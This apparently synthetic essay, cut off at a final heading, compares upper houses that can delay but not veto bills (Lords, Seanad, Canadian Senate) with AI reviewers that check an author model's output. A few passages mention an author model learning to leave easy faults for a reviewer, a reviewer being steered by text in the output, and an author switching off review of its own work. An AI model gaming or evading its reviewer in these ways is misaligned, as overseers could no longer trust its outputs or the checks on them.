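# Upper houses that can delay but not veto, as a model for AI reviewers

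## What a revising chamber does and what an AI reviewer does

Most countries have a parliament with one house, but 79 have two, according to Svoren's *Comparing Upper Chambers Across the World*, a 2025 paper from the British House of Lords. Voters usually elect the lower house directly, and the upper house fills its seats another way, often by appointment or indirect election. Much of an upper house's work is on bills (proposed laws) that the lower house has already passed. An upper house that mainly examines and amends such bills is called a revising chamber. Some revising chambers can reject a bill outright, while others have only a suspensive veto, the power to delay a bill for a fixed time, after which the lower house can pass it alone.

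Companies that build AI systems have begun to set up a similar pair. One model, the author model, writes an answer or a piece of code, and a second system, the AI reviewer, checks it before it takes effect. The builders have to decide what the reviewer may do when it disagrees and who gets the last word, meaning the right to settle the matter after the reviewer objects. Britain set rules on this for its two houses in 1911 and changed them in 1949. Ireland and Canada chose different rules. All three sets of rules have long records of use, which AI review does not yet have.

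A second house is useful even if it is no wiser than the first, because a fresh reading catches oversights whoever does it. Svoren calls this redundancy. The two houses also tend to read bills differently. A lower house mostly debates the principle of a bill, while members of an upper house usually have more time and less party pressure, and go through the detail. The case for a second house weakens as the two grow alike. In Italy, where voters choose both chambers on the same day under the same system, Svoren finds gridlock instead of reconsideration.

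### How a bill passes through two houses

At Westminster a bill can start in either house. It goes through a formal first reading, a second reading on its general principle, a committee stage for the detail, a report stage for further changes, and a final third reading. The other house then repeats all five stages, and both must agree on the same text before the king's assent makes it law.

When the Lords amend a bill from the Commons, it goes back to MPs, who respond to each amendment. According to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary ping pong*, MPs can accept the amendment, accept it with changes, reject it with a reason, or reject it and offer a substitute. The Lords can then give way, propose a substitute of their own, or insist on their amendment. This exchange, nicknamed ping-pong, rarely lasts many rounds, because the Lords normally see their job as asking MPs "are you sure?"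 and try not to frustrate the elected house. If one house insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it, the whole bill falls.

The Lords' power to delay a bill comes from their power to withhold agreement. If they withhold it, the bill dies for that session of Parliament, and the government has to bring it back in the next session, when the Commons can pass it alone. The European Parliamentary Elections Bill fell this way in 1997–98. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* lists the resulting Act of 1999 as one of only seven that have become law without the Lords' consent under the procedure for ordinary bills.

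### Advise, amend, delay, veto

A second house can do four things with a bill: advise on it, amend it, delay it or veto it. A house that can only advise sends its views to the other house, which is free to ignore them. In Ireland, for example, the Seanad (the upper house) can only make recommendations on money bills, which cover tax and public spending, and the Dáil (the elected lower house) can accept or reject them. A house that can amend changes the text itself, and the other house has to respond to the change, though it can still vote it down. Delay keeps a bill from taking effect for a period, while a veto blocks it for good unless the members who cast it change their minds.

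Three chambers hold quite different combinations of these powers. The table draws on the *Parliament Act 1911* with its 1949 changes for the United Kingdom, the constitution in the Irish Statute Book for Ireland, and, for Canada, the *British North America Act 1867* and the amending rules in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*.

| Chamber | Most bills | Money bills | Special cases |
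|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords (UK) | Amend; delay of about a year | Delay of one month | Veto over bills to prolong a parliament past five years |
| Seanad (Ireland) | Amend; delay of 90 days | Advise within 21 days | The Dáil can shorten the 90 days in an emergency if the President agrees |
| Senate (Canada) | Amend; full veto | Full veto, though the bills must start in the Commons | Delay of 180 days on constitutional amendments that need the provinces' consent |

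"Delay but no veto" therefore accurately describes the Lords' legal position on most bills, but it describes the Canadian Senate only in practice. Under the 1867 Act, Canada's laws need the "advice and consent" of both houses, so a bill fails if the Senate refuses it. Senators seldom use that power, and Svoren, who rates chambers more by what they do than by what the law permits, classes the Senate as "delay and advisory". Canadian law limits the Senate to a true suspensive veto only for some constitutional amendments. The Senate keeps its full veto over amendments that the federal Parliament can make alone, such as many of those concerning its own two houses.

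The texts also differ in what happens when the time runs out, and anyone designing a pause for an AI system faces the same choice. A British money bill goes ahead automatically after a month, and an Irish one after 21 days. On other bills the elected house has to act again. The British Commons must pass the bill a second time. After the first 90 days, the Dáil has 180 days to resolve that the bill has passed, and if it does nothing, the bill does not become law by this route. Canada's Commons must adopt its constitutional resolution again. An automatic expiry delays the elected house, while a required second vote also makes it decide again with the objection in front of it.

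Ireland also allows the Seanad's time to review a bill to be cut short when the government certifies an emergency and the Dáil and the President agree. The resulting law lapses after 90 days unless both houses extend it.

### The same powers for an AI reviewer

Microsoft's Researcher, an AI agent that compiles reports for office workers, is a commercial example of a drafter paired with a reviewer. As gauravanand (2026) described it on Microsoft's community site, one model plans the task, searches and writes a draft, and a second reviews and refines it before the final report. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program*, OpenAI's GPT writes the drafts and Anthropic's Claude reviews them.

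An AI reviewer with the power to advise writes comments, and the author model or a person decides what to do with them. One with the power to amend edits the answer or substitutes its own. This can be a greater power than any amending power at Westminster, because a Lords amendment goes back to the Commons for a vote, while a reviewer's edit may go straight to the user. The reviewer then makes the final decision, perhaps without the designer having intended it. A reviewer with the power to delay can place a hold on the output, which ends at a deadline or when someone answers the objection. One with a veto can keep the output from the user permanently.

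In politics, Svoren notes, delay alone can upset the government's legislative calendar and send a strong signal of opposition. But a model that waits a minute and learns nothing new has no reason to change its answer. An AI reviewer's hold therefore needs a task attached to it, such as a second attempt by the author model after seeing the objection, a test that a program can run, or human review.

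### Repairs and spoils

Review can make an output worse. A repair is a change by review that turns a wrong output into a right one, and a spoil is a change that turns a right output into a wrong one. For any batch of outputs that someone can mark right or wrong,

final correct outputs = original correct outputs + repairs − spoils.

Revision changes the number of right answers by exactly the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) sets out the four possible outcomes when a model revises an answer. The other two, right answers that stay right and wrong answers that stay wrong, don't change the total.

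A reviewer that helps an author model can do slightly more harm than good once that model improves. For example, a hypothetical reviewer might repair 40% of the wrong answers it sees and spoil 5% of the right ones. If the author model gets 160 of 200 answers right, the reviewer repairs 16 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 8 of the 160 right ones, which raises the number of right answers to 168. If the author model improves and gets 180 right, the same reviewer repairs 8 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 9 of the 180 right ones, which lowers the number to 179.

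If *p* is the share of answers that are right at the start, *r* the share of wrong answers the reviewer repairs and *s* the share of right answers it spoils, review changes the share of correct answers by (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*. Review therefore helps only when *r*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). That threshold is 4 when the author model is right 80% of the time and 9 when it is right 90% of the time. The invented reviewer's ratio is 8, so it raises accuracy at 80% but not at 90%. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) derives the same threshold and points out that a model that is right 90% of the time still loses accuracy if it is twice as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% the threshold is 19, and Reitich (2026) shows in *Correction and Corruption* that a reviewer that spoils more than one right answer in 19 then lowers the total even if it repairs every error. Better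 author models therefore need reviewers that spoil fewer right answers.

Recent models vary in how much their revisions help. *SIRIS* (2026) had models judge whether errors in a simulator undermined the research recommendations based on it, and then review their own judgments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong judgments and spoiled 10 right ones. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15, so its harmful changes nearly cancelled out its useful ones. These models were checking their own work, and a separate reviewer might do better or worse.

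Final accuracy alone doesn't show how many wrong answers a reviewer corrects or how many right ones it spoils. In one test in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), a model began with 124 of 200 mathematics problems right. Unrestricted feedback corrected five answers and spoiled three, for a total of 126. A narrower kind of feedback corrected one and spoiled none, for a total of 125.

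How often a reviewer repairs or spoils a choice depends on its powers as well as its skill. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had small open models make 96 policy choices, had the same model review each choice, and then applied identical reviews under two rules. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the original. Under the narrow rule, it did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original broke a fixed constraint and the replacement did not. Qwen3-8B had made the best choice in 8 cases before review. The broad rule produced 2 repairs and 7 spoils, leaving 3 best choices, while the narrow rule produced 1 repair and no spoils, leaving 9. The broad rule did better with Mistral-Small-24B, which began with 4 best choices. It produced 6 repairs and 4 spoils, leaving 6 best choices, while the narrow rule changed nothing. Both models did poorly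 on the task before review, so the difference between the rules is more informative than the scores.

The identity fits some of the four powers better than others. Advice adds repairs or spoils only when the author model acts on it. A hold adds them only if somebody changes the answer in the meantime, but it always takes time. Vetoes have to be counted separately, because blocking a wrong answer does not give the user a right one, and blocking a right answer takes away something useful without making it wrong. The identity fits legislation worst, since there is no answer key for an Act of Parliament. The available evidence on the chambers is amendments, delays and defeats, and how the elected house responded to them.

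### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to set a chamber beside an AI reviewer despite these differences.

Deference means giving way to another body's judgment despite disagreeing and being able to resist. The Lords defer to the Commons when they drop an amendment they still think is right. With two AI models, the author can instead defer to the reviewer. If the author model gives in to every objection, the reviewer in effect decides the answer, even though its formal role is only to advise.

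Legitimacy is a body's accepted right to use its powers, whether that right rests on election, expertise, law or fair procedure. Canada's Senate has legal powers but is unelected, and Svoren attributes its restraint to the lack of an election. In a ruling on plans for Senate elections, quoted in Maclean's, the Supreme Court of Canada similarly contrasted a "complementary legislative body of sober second thought" with one that has a popular mandate. An AI reviewer is also unelected, so its legitimacy would have to rest on something like a measured record of repairs and spoils, or on rules that its users have accepted.

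A reviewer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check. In Ireland, the prime minister nominates 11 of the Seanad's 60 members, which helps the government secure a majority in the house that reviews its bills. An AI reviewer could similarly be captured by training that rewards approval, or by text in the output under review that steers its verdict.

Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could have led to any other result. Svoren describes the Seanad as often little more than a rubber stamp. A low rate of objection does not prove rubber-stamping, because a reviewer checking the work of a very good author model should approve nearly everything. An AI reviewer can be tested directly by inserting outputs with known errors and counting how many it approves. An upper house can't be tested with deliberately faulty bills, so the evidence has to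 come from whether governments ever change a bill because of what the upper house did.

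## The House of Lords: a year's delay and the customs that limit it

Until 1911 the House of Lords could veto any bill. It lost that power after blocking the "People's Budget" of 1909, according to the Institute for Government. The Parliament Act 1911 replaced the veto with a delay of up to two years, and the Parliament Act 1949 cut the delay to about one. Governments have seldom needed either Act to get an ordinary bill past the Lords, because one house usually gives way before the delay runs out. Customs about when the Lords should give way therefore matter at least as much as the law.

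### Passing a bill without the Lords

Under the *Parliament Act 1911*, as amended in 1949, a bill can become law without the Lords' consent only if the Commons passes it in two successive sessions of Parliament and the Lords do not pass it in either. A session usually lasts about a year, and the Act attaches conditions to each one.

The year's delay starts when MPs give the bill its second reading in the first session. The Commons has to pass the bill and send it to the Lords at least a month before that session ends. The bill then counts as rejected if peers (members of the Lords) vote it down, have not finished with it when the session ends, or insist on amendments that MPs refuse. The last of these is the most common, according to the Hansard Society's guide to the procedure, *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024).

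In the second session, the Commons passes the same bill again and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the session ends. At least a year must pass between the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session and its third reading there in the second. If the Lords reject the bill again, it goes to the king for his assent unless the Commons decides otherwise. The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, must certify that the bill has met the conditions, and no court can question the certificate. The same rules apply if a general election falls between the two sessions.

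The shortest possible delay is 13 months: the year plus the month that the Lords must have in the second session. But the count starts at the bill's first Commons second reading, before the Lords have received it. Suppose MPs give a bill its second reading on 1 February and pass it on 1 June, and the Lords refuse it in July. If the Commons passes it again on 2 February the next year, the Lords have until at least 2 March. By then, 13 months have passed since the original second reading, but only nine since the Commons first passed the bill to the Lords.

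The delay can also be much longer than the minimum, because the Commons must wait for a new session to try again. The session that opened after the 2024 election lasted until 29 April 2026. If the Lords rejected a bill early in a session that long, the Commons would have to wait well over a year to start again.

The bill must stay the same between the two sessions, with two exceptions. The Commons can make changes that the passage of time requires. It can also add amendments that the Lords made in the first session, including ones that MPs rejected. The government chooses whether to do this, so it can accept part of what the Lords wanted without restarting the delay.

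The Commons can also offer a compromise when it sends the bill up for the second time, by attaching a list of suggested amendments and leaving the bill itself unchanged. Any suggestions the Lords accept become part of the bill. If the Lords reject the bill anyway, the Commons can still pass its original text. An AI author model could similarly offer a revised answer during a hold and keep the right to release the original when the hold ends.

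The Hansard Society says it is "far from clear" what counts as rejection in the second session if peers never vote the bill down. If the Lords simply kept debating, the Speaker could face a hard decision about whether that counted as rejection.

### Where the Acts do not apply

The most important exception is a bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, which the Lords can still veto. Without that veto, a Commons majority could wait out the Lords' objection, postpone the next election and stay in office. The Commons has the last word because voters elect it, and this is the one kind of bill that would let it avoid facing them. There may be a similar case for letting an AI reviewer veto a narrow class of actions, such as an author model switching off the review of its own work.

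Several other gaps come from the procedure itself:

- The Acts do not cover bills that start in the Lords. Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber?*, put these at roughly a third of all bills. Meg Russell, a political scientist, directs the Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London.
- They do not cover private bills, which apply to particular people or organisations, or bills that reach the Lords in the last month of a session.
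- They do not cover secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act. The Lords can reject these rules outright, but between 1968 and 2007 they did so only three times.
- In practice they help only government bills. The Hansard Society thinks it would take "a very peculiar combination of circumstances" to pass a backbencher's bill this way, a limit that mattered for the assisted dying bill of 2024 to 2026.

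The Speaker decides which bills qualify for the faster route for money bills, and the definition is narrow. The Finance Bill, which puts the government's tax plans into law, often fails to qualify because it also covers tax administration.

### Seven Acts in more than a century

Parliament's website lists the seven Acts passed under the longer procedure. Three passed under the original 1911 rules: the Government of Ireland Act and the Welsh Church Act, both in 1914, and the Parliament Act in 1949. Four have passed since the delay became shorter: the War Crimes Act in 1991, the European Parliamentary Elections Act in 1999, the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act in 2000 and the Hunting Act in 2004.

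The Commons first passed the bill that became the 1949 Act in 1947, and the Labour government had to wait out the existing, longer delay before the bill could become law and shorten it. In three other cases, in 1913, 1975–76 and 1976–77, a government brought a bill back for a second session and the Lords agreed to it after all.

Such a small number shows that few disputes between the two houses run to the end, but not how often the houses disagree or which of them gives way. The Lords often back down in the first session because they know the Commons can pass the bill without them, though the Hansard Society considers it impossible to estimate how often this happens. Ministers also have a reason to settle, since they may prefer a concession now to a year's delay. Either explanation would produce a small number, so evidence of which house gives way has to come from what happens to individual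 amendments.

### The Salisbury convention and the custom of giving way

The best-known limit on the Lords is the Salisbury convention, a custom that they do not vote down a government bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's election manifesto. It dates from 1945, when Labour won a landslide in the Commons but had just 16 peers, according to the Institute for Government. The Lords can still amend such a bill, and often do.

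Nobody can enforce the convention, and peers disagree about how far it goes. In Russell's 2007 survey, 66% of peers agreed that the Lords should not block government bills at second reading, but only 41% said the same of third reading. Support was strongest in Labour, which was in government and so benefited from the convention. Among its peers, 89% opposed blocking bills at second reading, compared with 58% of Liberal Democrats. The Liberal Democrats argued that the convention belonged to a time when Conservatives dominated the Lords, and their leader in the house renewed the argument after the 2015 election.

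The Lords rarely reject a government bill outright, whether or not it was in a manifesto. They rejected two at second reading, one in 2000 and one in 2007. Both would have limited trial by jury, and neither was a manifesto bill.

Most disputes are over amendments, and the houses settle them by passing the bill back and forth, known as ping-pong. For much of the 20th century, the Lords dropped an amendment almost as soon as MPs rejected it. In the three years from October 1974, the Commons rejected more than 400 Lords amendments, and peers gave way on nearly all of them. Russell's figures allow a comparison with later parliaments. Here, a government defeat is any Lords vote the government loses, and the Lords "insist" when they stand by an amendment after the Commons has rejected it.

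| Period | Party in government | Government defeats in the Lords | Bills on which the Lords insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Labour | 343 | 4 |
| 1979–97 | Conservative | 241 | 3 |
| 1997–2001 | Labour | 108 | 5 |
| 2001–05 | Labour | 245 | 17 |
| 2005–07 | Labour | 107 | 11 |

The Lords defeated the Labour governments of the 1970s more often than those of the 2000s but stood by their amendments far less. The law did not change between the two periods, but the membership did. In 1999 Parliament removed 667 hereditary peers, mostly Conservatives, which left no party with a majority in the house. Russell argues that this made peers more willing to use powers they already had. She points out that the reform cannot be the whole explanation, because the Lords had already insisted four times on their amendments to a single bill in 1997–98.

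### The data bill of 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Bill shows how these customs work without the Parliament Acts. The government could not have used the Acts to force the bill through because it began in the Lords. The dispute was over AI companies training models on copyrighted books, music and films. Beeban Kidron, a film producer who sits as a crossbencher (a peer with no party), wanted the companies to reveal which works they had used.

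The Lords added her proposals to the bill before it first went to the Commons. Ministers removed them in committee in March 2025, and MPs voted down an attempt to restore them, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*. The two houses then sent the bill back and forth for about a month.

- On 12 May, peers voted to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. As the law firm BCLP's *AI and Copyright* (2025) explains, the amendments also gave enforcement powers to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator. MPs refused on the ground that enforcement could cost public money, which is traditionally the business of the Commons.
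- On 19 May, peers passed a weaker version. Kidron had dropped the specific enforcement requirements and changed "must" to "may", according to the publishers' association PPA (2025), so that the amendment no longer committed the government to spending. MPs overturned this one too.
- On 2 June, Kidron asked for less again. Her new amendment, in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), left the companies alone and put duties on the government. Within three months of publishing a planned report on AI and copyright, ministers would have to make a statement to the Commons on the scale of infringement. They would also have to bring forward a draft bill on transparency. The minister told peers that industry wanted "certainty, not constitutional crises", but they passed the amendment.
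- On 3 June, MPs rejected it, giving as their reason that the statement was unnecessary.
- On 4 June, the government offered substitutes of its own, as Parallel Parliament records. Peers kept to Kidron's amendment.
- On 10 June, MPs insisted on their refusal and again proposed substitutes. A bare refusal at this point would have killed the bill, but the substitutes gave peers something else to agree to.
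- On 11 June, the Lords gave way.

In the last debate, one of Kidron's allies said that neither of them had wanted to "collapse" the bill, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. They could have done so, and the government would then have had to start again with a new bill. Peers gave way even though the law put them in a stronger position than they have on most bills, so it was their own view of what an unelected house should do that limited them.

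The Lords did win some concessions. Ministers agreed to deliver the report and an impact assessment within nine months instead of twelve, and to make a progress statement in the meantime, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues* reported. They also widened the report to cover models trained overseas and the enforcement of any rules, including who should do it. The minister said both topics came from Kidron's original amendment. But the Act has no duty of disclosure and no promise of a draft bill. The law firm Matheson concluded in *UK’s Data (Use and Access) Bill Passes the Lords Despite AI Concerns* that it contains no substantive provisions on AI models' use of copyrighted material.

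The Lords asked for less in each round of the exchange, and the government granted a few parts that mattered little to it. An AI reviewer that bargains with an author model could likewise weaken its objection until the author accepts it, leaving the original fault in the answer. The log would then record an agreement. It would be safer to check the final answer against the first objection than against the last.

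### How often ministers give way

Counting government defeats is the simplest way to measure the Lords' activity, but a high count does not by itself show that the Lords are achieving more. It can also mean that ministers are listening less. Russell (2015), in *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament*, counted 458 defeats of Labour governments between 1999 and 2010. Defeats reached a record 128 in the 2021–22 session. Anderson (2022), in *Examining last session’s record-breaking number of government defeats*, attributes the record to the Johnson government's controversial programme and its occasional refusal of compromises that earlier governments would probably have made.

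Individual cases support this. Rishi Sunak's government lost all seven votes in one round on its bill to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, according to press reports quoted in *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?* (Ridley-Castle, 2024). The bill still became law in April 2024. Defeats have continued under Labour. On 27 April 2026, two days before the session ended, peers voted by 316 to 165 to insist on amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, according to the official record (UK Parliament, *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, 2026). A defeat so late in the session adds to the pressure on ministers, who have only days left to save the bill.

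Russell and her colleague Sciara traced the outcome of every government defeat in the Lords from 1999 to 2006, 274 in all after leaving out repeat votes on the same dispute during ping-pong. They judged that the government rejected the Lords' position outright in 42% of cases and made only very minor concessions in another 17%. In the remaining 40%, or 110 cases, it accepted the Lords' position wholly or in substance.

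Russell later extended the period to 2012 and looked at 406 defeats on legislation. The Lords achieved a policy "win" or a "draw" in 44% of them. In a lecture printed in Papers on Parliament (2007), she said that the government went at least some way to meet the Lords in 60% of cases. These figures are compatible because the lowest includes only outcomes close to what the Lords asked for, while the highest also includes token concessions.

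Telling a compromise from a defeat with a face-saving gesture takes judgement. When a peer asked in 2000 how many defeats had ended in acceptance and how many in compromise, the government's chief whip in the Lords replied that this was "a matter of interpretation", according to the answer published by UK Parliament. On the data bill, the Lords got very little of the disclosure duty they backed on 12 May, but did somewhat better against their 2 June request for a statement and a draft bill. Anyone scoring an AI reviewer's objections would also have to choose which request to measure the outcome against, unless the task has an answer key.

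Russell found that the Lords were more likely to prevail on major policy than on minor matters. Their successes included greater oversight by judges in anti-terrorism law and the removal of a proposed offence of religious hatred. Russell and Sciara reported in *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* that the margin of the vote did not help to predict the outcome. Support in the Commons seems to matter more. Russell wrote in The Conversation that governments with loyal MPs can readily overturn a defeat, and that peers then usually back down. A government whose own MPs are wavering may have to change its policy, because the Lords' objection gives those MPs a second chance to rebel.

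Counting defeats also misses the concessions ministers make to avoid them. Russell and her colleagues traced 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills through both houses. Parliament agreed to 95% of the government's own amendments and 4% of everyone else's. These rates overstate ministers' control, because nearly three-quarters of the government's amendments had little policy content. The researchers traced more than 60% of the rest to other parliamentarians, usually to a member who had withdrawn an amendment after a minister promised to reconsider. These figures include pressure from MPs as well as peers, so only part of this influence came from the Lords.

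Some of the influence comes even before a bill is introduced. After 1997, ministers who wanted to introduce a bill had to give colleagues a written "Lords Handling Strategy", listing the likely objections and the plans for dealing with them. Civil servants sometimes held concessions back for use in the Lords, even when MPs had already asked for them. A count of accepted amendments can therefore understate the influence of the Lords on bills that ministers changed in advance, and overstate it on bills where the government had already decided to concede. A count of the faults an AI reviewer catches could mislead in the same way if the author model learns which faults the reviewer looks for. The author model might make fewer of them, or it might learn to leave in a few easy ones for the reviewer to find.

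### Expertise, party balance and the lack of an election

Defenders of the Lords argue that it provides scrutiny that MPs have little time for. In *The Challenge of Lords Reform*, Horne (2026) draws on his experience as a legal adviser to committees of both houses. He found that constituency work and party pressure made sustained scrutiny hard for MPs, while the Lords benefited from members with technical knowledge and a fairly collaborative way of working. Lord True, who leads the Conservatives in the Lords, points to its freedom from the timetables that cut debates short in the Commons. He says that as Leader of the House from 2022 to 2024 he refused every proposal to limit that freedom, even though his Conservative government was suffering record defeats.

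A second argument is that no party controls the Lords. At the 1997 election Labour won 63% of the seats in the Commons with 43% of the vote. Russell argued in her lecture that the Lords after 1999 reflected the parties' shares of the vote better than the Commons did. Before 1999, a Conservative government could call in hereditary peers who almost never attended, and a Labour government depended on Conservative restraint. Since then, any government has had to persuade peers outside its own party.

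Surveys suggest that this change improved the standing of the house even though it was unelected. In 2004, 57% of MPs thought that the reform had made the Lords more legitimate, and 76% of peers agreed in 2007, though Russell notes that this answer was convenient for them. About two-thirds of the public polled thought that the Lords were justified in blocking an unpopular bill, even one from the governing party's manifesto. These results fit poorly with the political scientist Arend Lijphart's theory, which ties a chamber's real influence to direct election, because the Lords became more assertive without any election, after their party balance changed. But the surveys are about 20 years old, and approval of a house that blocks unpopular bills may depend on which bills people have in mind.

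The argument from expertise is weaker for votes. Independent experts mostly sit as crossbenchers, and in Russell's data they seldom decided the result, because few of them voted and they did not vote together. The Liberal Democrats decided it more often. Of 283 government defeats between 1999 and 2005, only 12 happened when they supported the government. Party also mattered in the April 2026 vote on the schools bill, when 184 of the 316 peers in the majority were Conservatives. Expertise may have more influence in committees and in private talks with ministers, where nobody records who changed whose mind.

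Opponents of the present house object mainly to how its members are chosen. Almost all new peers are appointed on the recommendation of the government or an opposition party. Opher (2026), an MP who chairs a cross-party group for reform, calls this system "the ultimate exercise in cronyism" in *Reform of the House of Lords is long overdue*. He accepts that many peers bring knowledge and experience. He also objects that the limits on the house are only conventions, so a handful of members can ignore them and keep talking until a bill runs out of time. He cites the assisted dying bill as proof.

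These two complaints call for different remedies. Elections would answer the first, but elected members might feel entitled to insist more often, which would worsen the second. Jack Straw, then Leader of the Commons, told a parliamentary committee in 2006 that each step in modernising the membership had increased the appetite for using the house's powers. A written limit on delay would answer the second complaint and leave appointments as they are. Better credentials and tighter limits are also separate choices for an AI reviewer, and a reviewer with better credentials may have more need of tighter limits.

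### Membership in late 2026

The last members who sat by inheritance lost that right when the session closed on 29 April 2026, under an Act that received royal assent on 18 March. The 1999 reform had let up to 92 hereditary peers stay on. According to the House of Lords Library, 85 of them still had seats on 10 March, all of them men, including 44 Conservatives, 31 crossbenchers and four from Labour.

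To get the bill through, the government promised a number of life peerages (seats held for life but not inherited) to the Conservatives and the crossbenchers, who said they relied on the experience of hereditary members. By 12 May the government had announced life peerages for 29 of the 85, allowing them to return. The bargain was typical of negotiations with the Lords, since ministers kept the principle of the bill and gave way on some of its effects.

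The change left party leaders in control of appointments. The House of Lords Appointments Commission vets their nominees for propriety but does not choose them. Russell had hoped for more. On the Hansard Society podcast *Labour's welfare meltdown* (July 2025), she described the bill as perhaps a once-in-a-generation chance to curb the prime minister's power of patronage and shrink the house.

A retirement age would at least reduce the numbers. In July 2026 a Lords committee proposed one that would start at 85 in July 2029 and fall one year at a time to 80. Figures in UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026) show that 147 current members would have to leave in the first year. An immediate limit of 80 would remove 250. In either case every party would lose members, Labour slightly more than the Conservatives.

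Larger plans are less certain. Mahmood (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham says he won’t hold back on early changes* that Andy Burnham, while running for the Labour leadership in June 2026, said he would cut the size of the house and replace it with a senate representing the regions. In October Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, the youngest peer at 30, brought forward a bill that would make the government consult on a replacement within six months and respond within another six. She told Mortimer (2026), in *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham’s Feet to the Fire*, that a seat in the Lords should not be a job for life. In *A Burnham premiership looks promising for constitutional reform*, the legal commentator Green judged fundamental change unlikely before the next general election.

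## The assisted dying bill, 2024 to 2026: delay, obstruction and a changed vote

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live get help to end their lives, if two doctors and an expert panel approved. The Commons passed it in June 2025. It died in the Lords ten months later, although peers never voted to reject it. When it came back to the Commons in September 2026, MPs voted it down. Critics of the Lords call this an abuse of the power to delay, while defenders see a good use of it.

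### Two years and three votes

Kim Leadbeater, a Labour backbencher, came first in the ballot that gives a few MPs time for a bill of their own, known as a private member's bill. She introduced hers on 16 October 2024, according to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*, and MPs backed its principle by 330 votes to 275 on 29 November. The government stayed neutral and the parties let their MPs vote as they chose. A committee of MPs then heard 50 witnesses and spent more than 100 hours on the text, according to *Seven Assisted Dying Bill opponents table 617 amendments between them* (2025) by Humanists UK, which campaigns for assisted dying. The Commons passed the bill by 314 votes to 291 on 20 June 2025.

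In September the Lords gave the bill a second reading without a vote and set up a committee to take more evidence. The detailed committee stage began on 14 November. *The assisted dying bill* (Matthew England, 2025) counted 970 amendments to the 51-page bill by that day. By late January there were 1,227, according to the campaign group My Death, My Decision (2026), slightly more than the 1,224 for the 552-page Companies Bill of 2005–06.

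The bill was still in committee after 14 days of debate. Peers last discussed it on 24 April 2026, and it fell when the session ended. Lauren Edwards, another Labour backbencher, came second in the next ballot and brought it back almost unchanged. On 11 September MPs rejected it at second reading by 286 votes to 270 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026).

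### How the bill ran out of time

Opponents can defeat a private member's bill just by delaying it until the session ends because, unlike a government bill, it can't be timetabled by the government in the Commons or carried over to the next session.

The Lords' rules made that easier. Nobody in the Lords selects which amendments to debate, so peers have to get through all of them. They debate related amendments in groups, but any peer can insist on a separate debate, as Matthew England, a researcher at the Hansard Society, explained. Lord Falconer, who was steering the bill through the Lords, hoped to finish ten groups on the first day. Peers finished two, which contained seven amendments in total, and spent about three hours on one of those amendments. Over the next six days they tabled another 101 amendments. England's figures implied more than 90 groups in all, which would take more than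 45 days at two groups a day, but the government had scheduled four days.

The government later added ten Fridays. According to the Hansard Society, this gave the bill more committee days than three much longer bills from the same session, which each had more than 600 amendments and took 12, 8 and 11 days. The quickest was the Planning and Infrastructure Bill, where peers dealt with 652 amendments in eight days, or about 81 a day. At that pace, the assisted dying bill's 1,227 amendments would have taken 15 days. This is a rough guide, because amendments vary in weight and sitting days vary in length. But it suggests that the number of amendments was nearly enough to run the bill out of time, even without unusually slow debate. After committee, the bill would still have needed a report stage, a third reading and the Commons' response to any changes.

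The government could have given the bill more time from the days reserved for its own bills. Its chief whip in the Lords refused to offer any because the government was neutral. But the session had a fixed end and debate had no limit, so staying neutral helped those who wanted the bill to fail.

Opponents could have tried to vote the bill down, but they thought outright rejection would be an unwise provocation. About two-thirds of the peers who spoke when the bill arrived in the Lords were against it, according to the magazine Prospect, but speakers may not be typical of the house, so nobody knows how a vote would have gone. An earlier assisted dying bill had stalled in the same way in 2014, after two days in committee. That caused little controversy because the bill had started in the Lords and MPs had never approved it.

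### Why the Parliament Acts were hard to use

The bill ran out of time in the Lords, which counted as a rejection under the Parliament Acts, so the Commons could have passed the same text again in the next session and overridden a second refusal. England and Fox (2026) explain in *The assisted dying bill* why a backbencher cannot count on the Commons passing a bill again. The sponsor must come in the top seven of the ballot to be sure of a second reading. The bill must then get through the Commons on the 13 Fridays reserved for private members' bills, without amendment, because the two texts must match. Two earlier attempts to use this route for private members' bills failed, one on a referendum about the European Union and one on importing hunting trophies.

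A government can remove most of these obstacles by giving the bill parliamentary time. England and Fox think it would arguably have a constitutional responsibility to do so once MPs had backed the identical bill at second reading. They also think it could do so without taking sides on assisted dying.

The rule about matching texts also stopped the bill's supporters from improving it. Edwards's version was the 2025 text plus three minor amendments that the Lords had agreed, according to Humanists UK's *Lauren Edwards MP’s Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill published* (2026). Even those three were a risk, because the Lords had never formally sent them to the Commons, so the Speaker would have had to decide whether the Acts allowed them. The Commons could have sent suggested amendments with the bill, but it has formally proposed such amendments only twice, and the Lords have never accepted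 one.

### A veto by a few members, or necessary scrutiny

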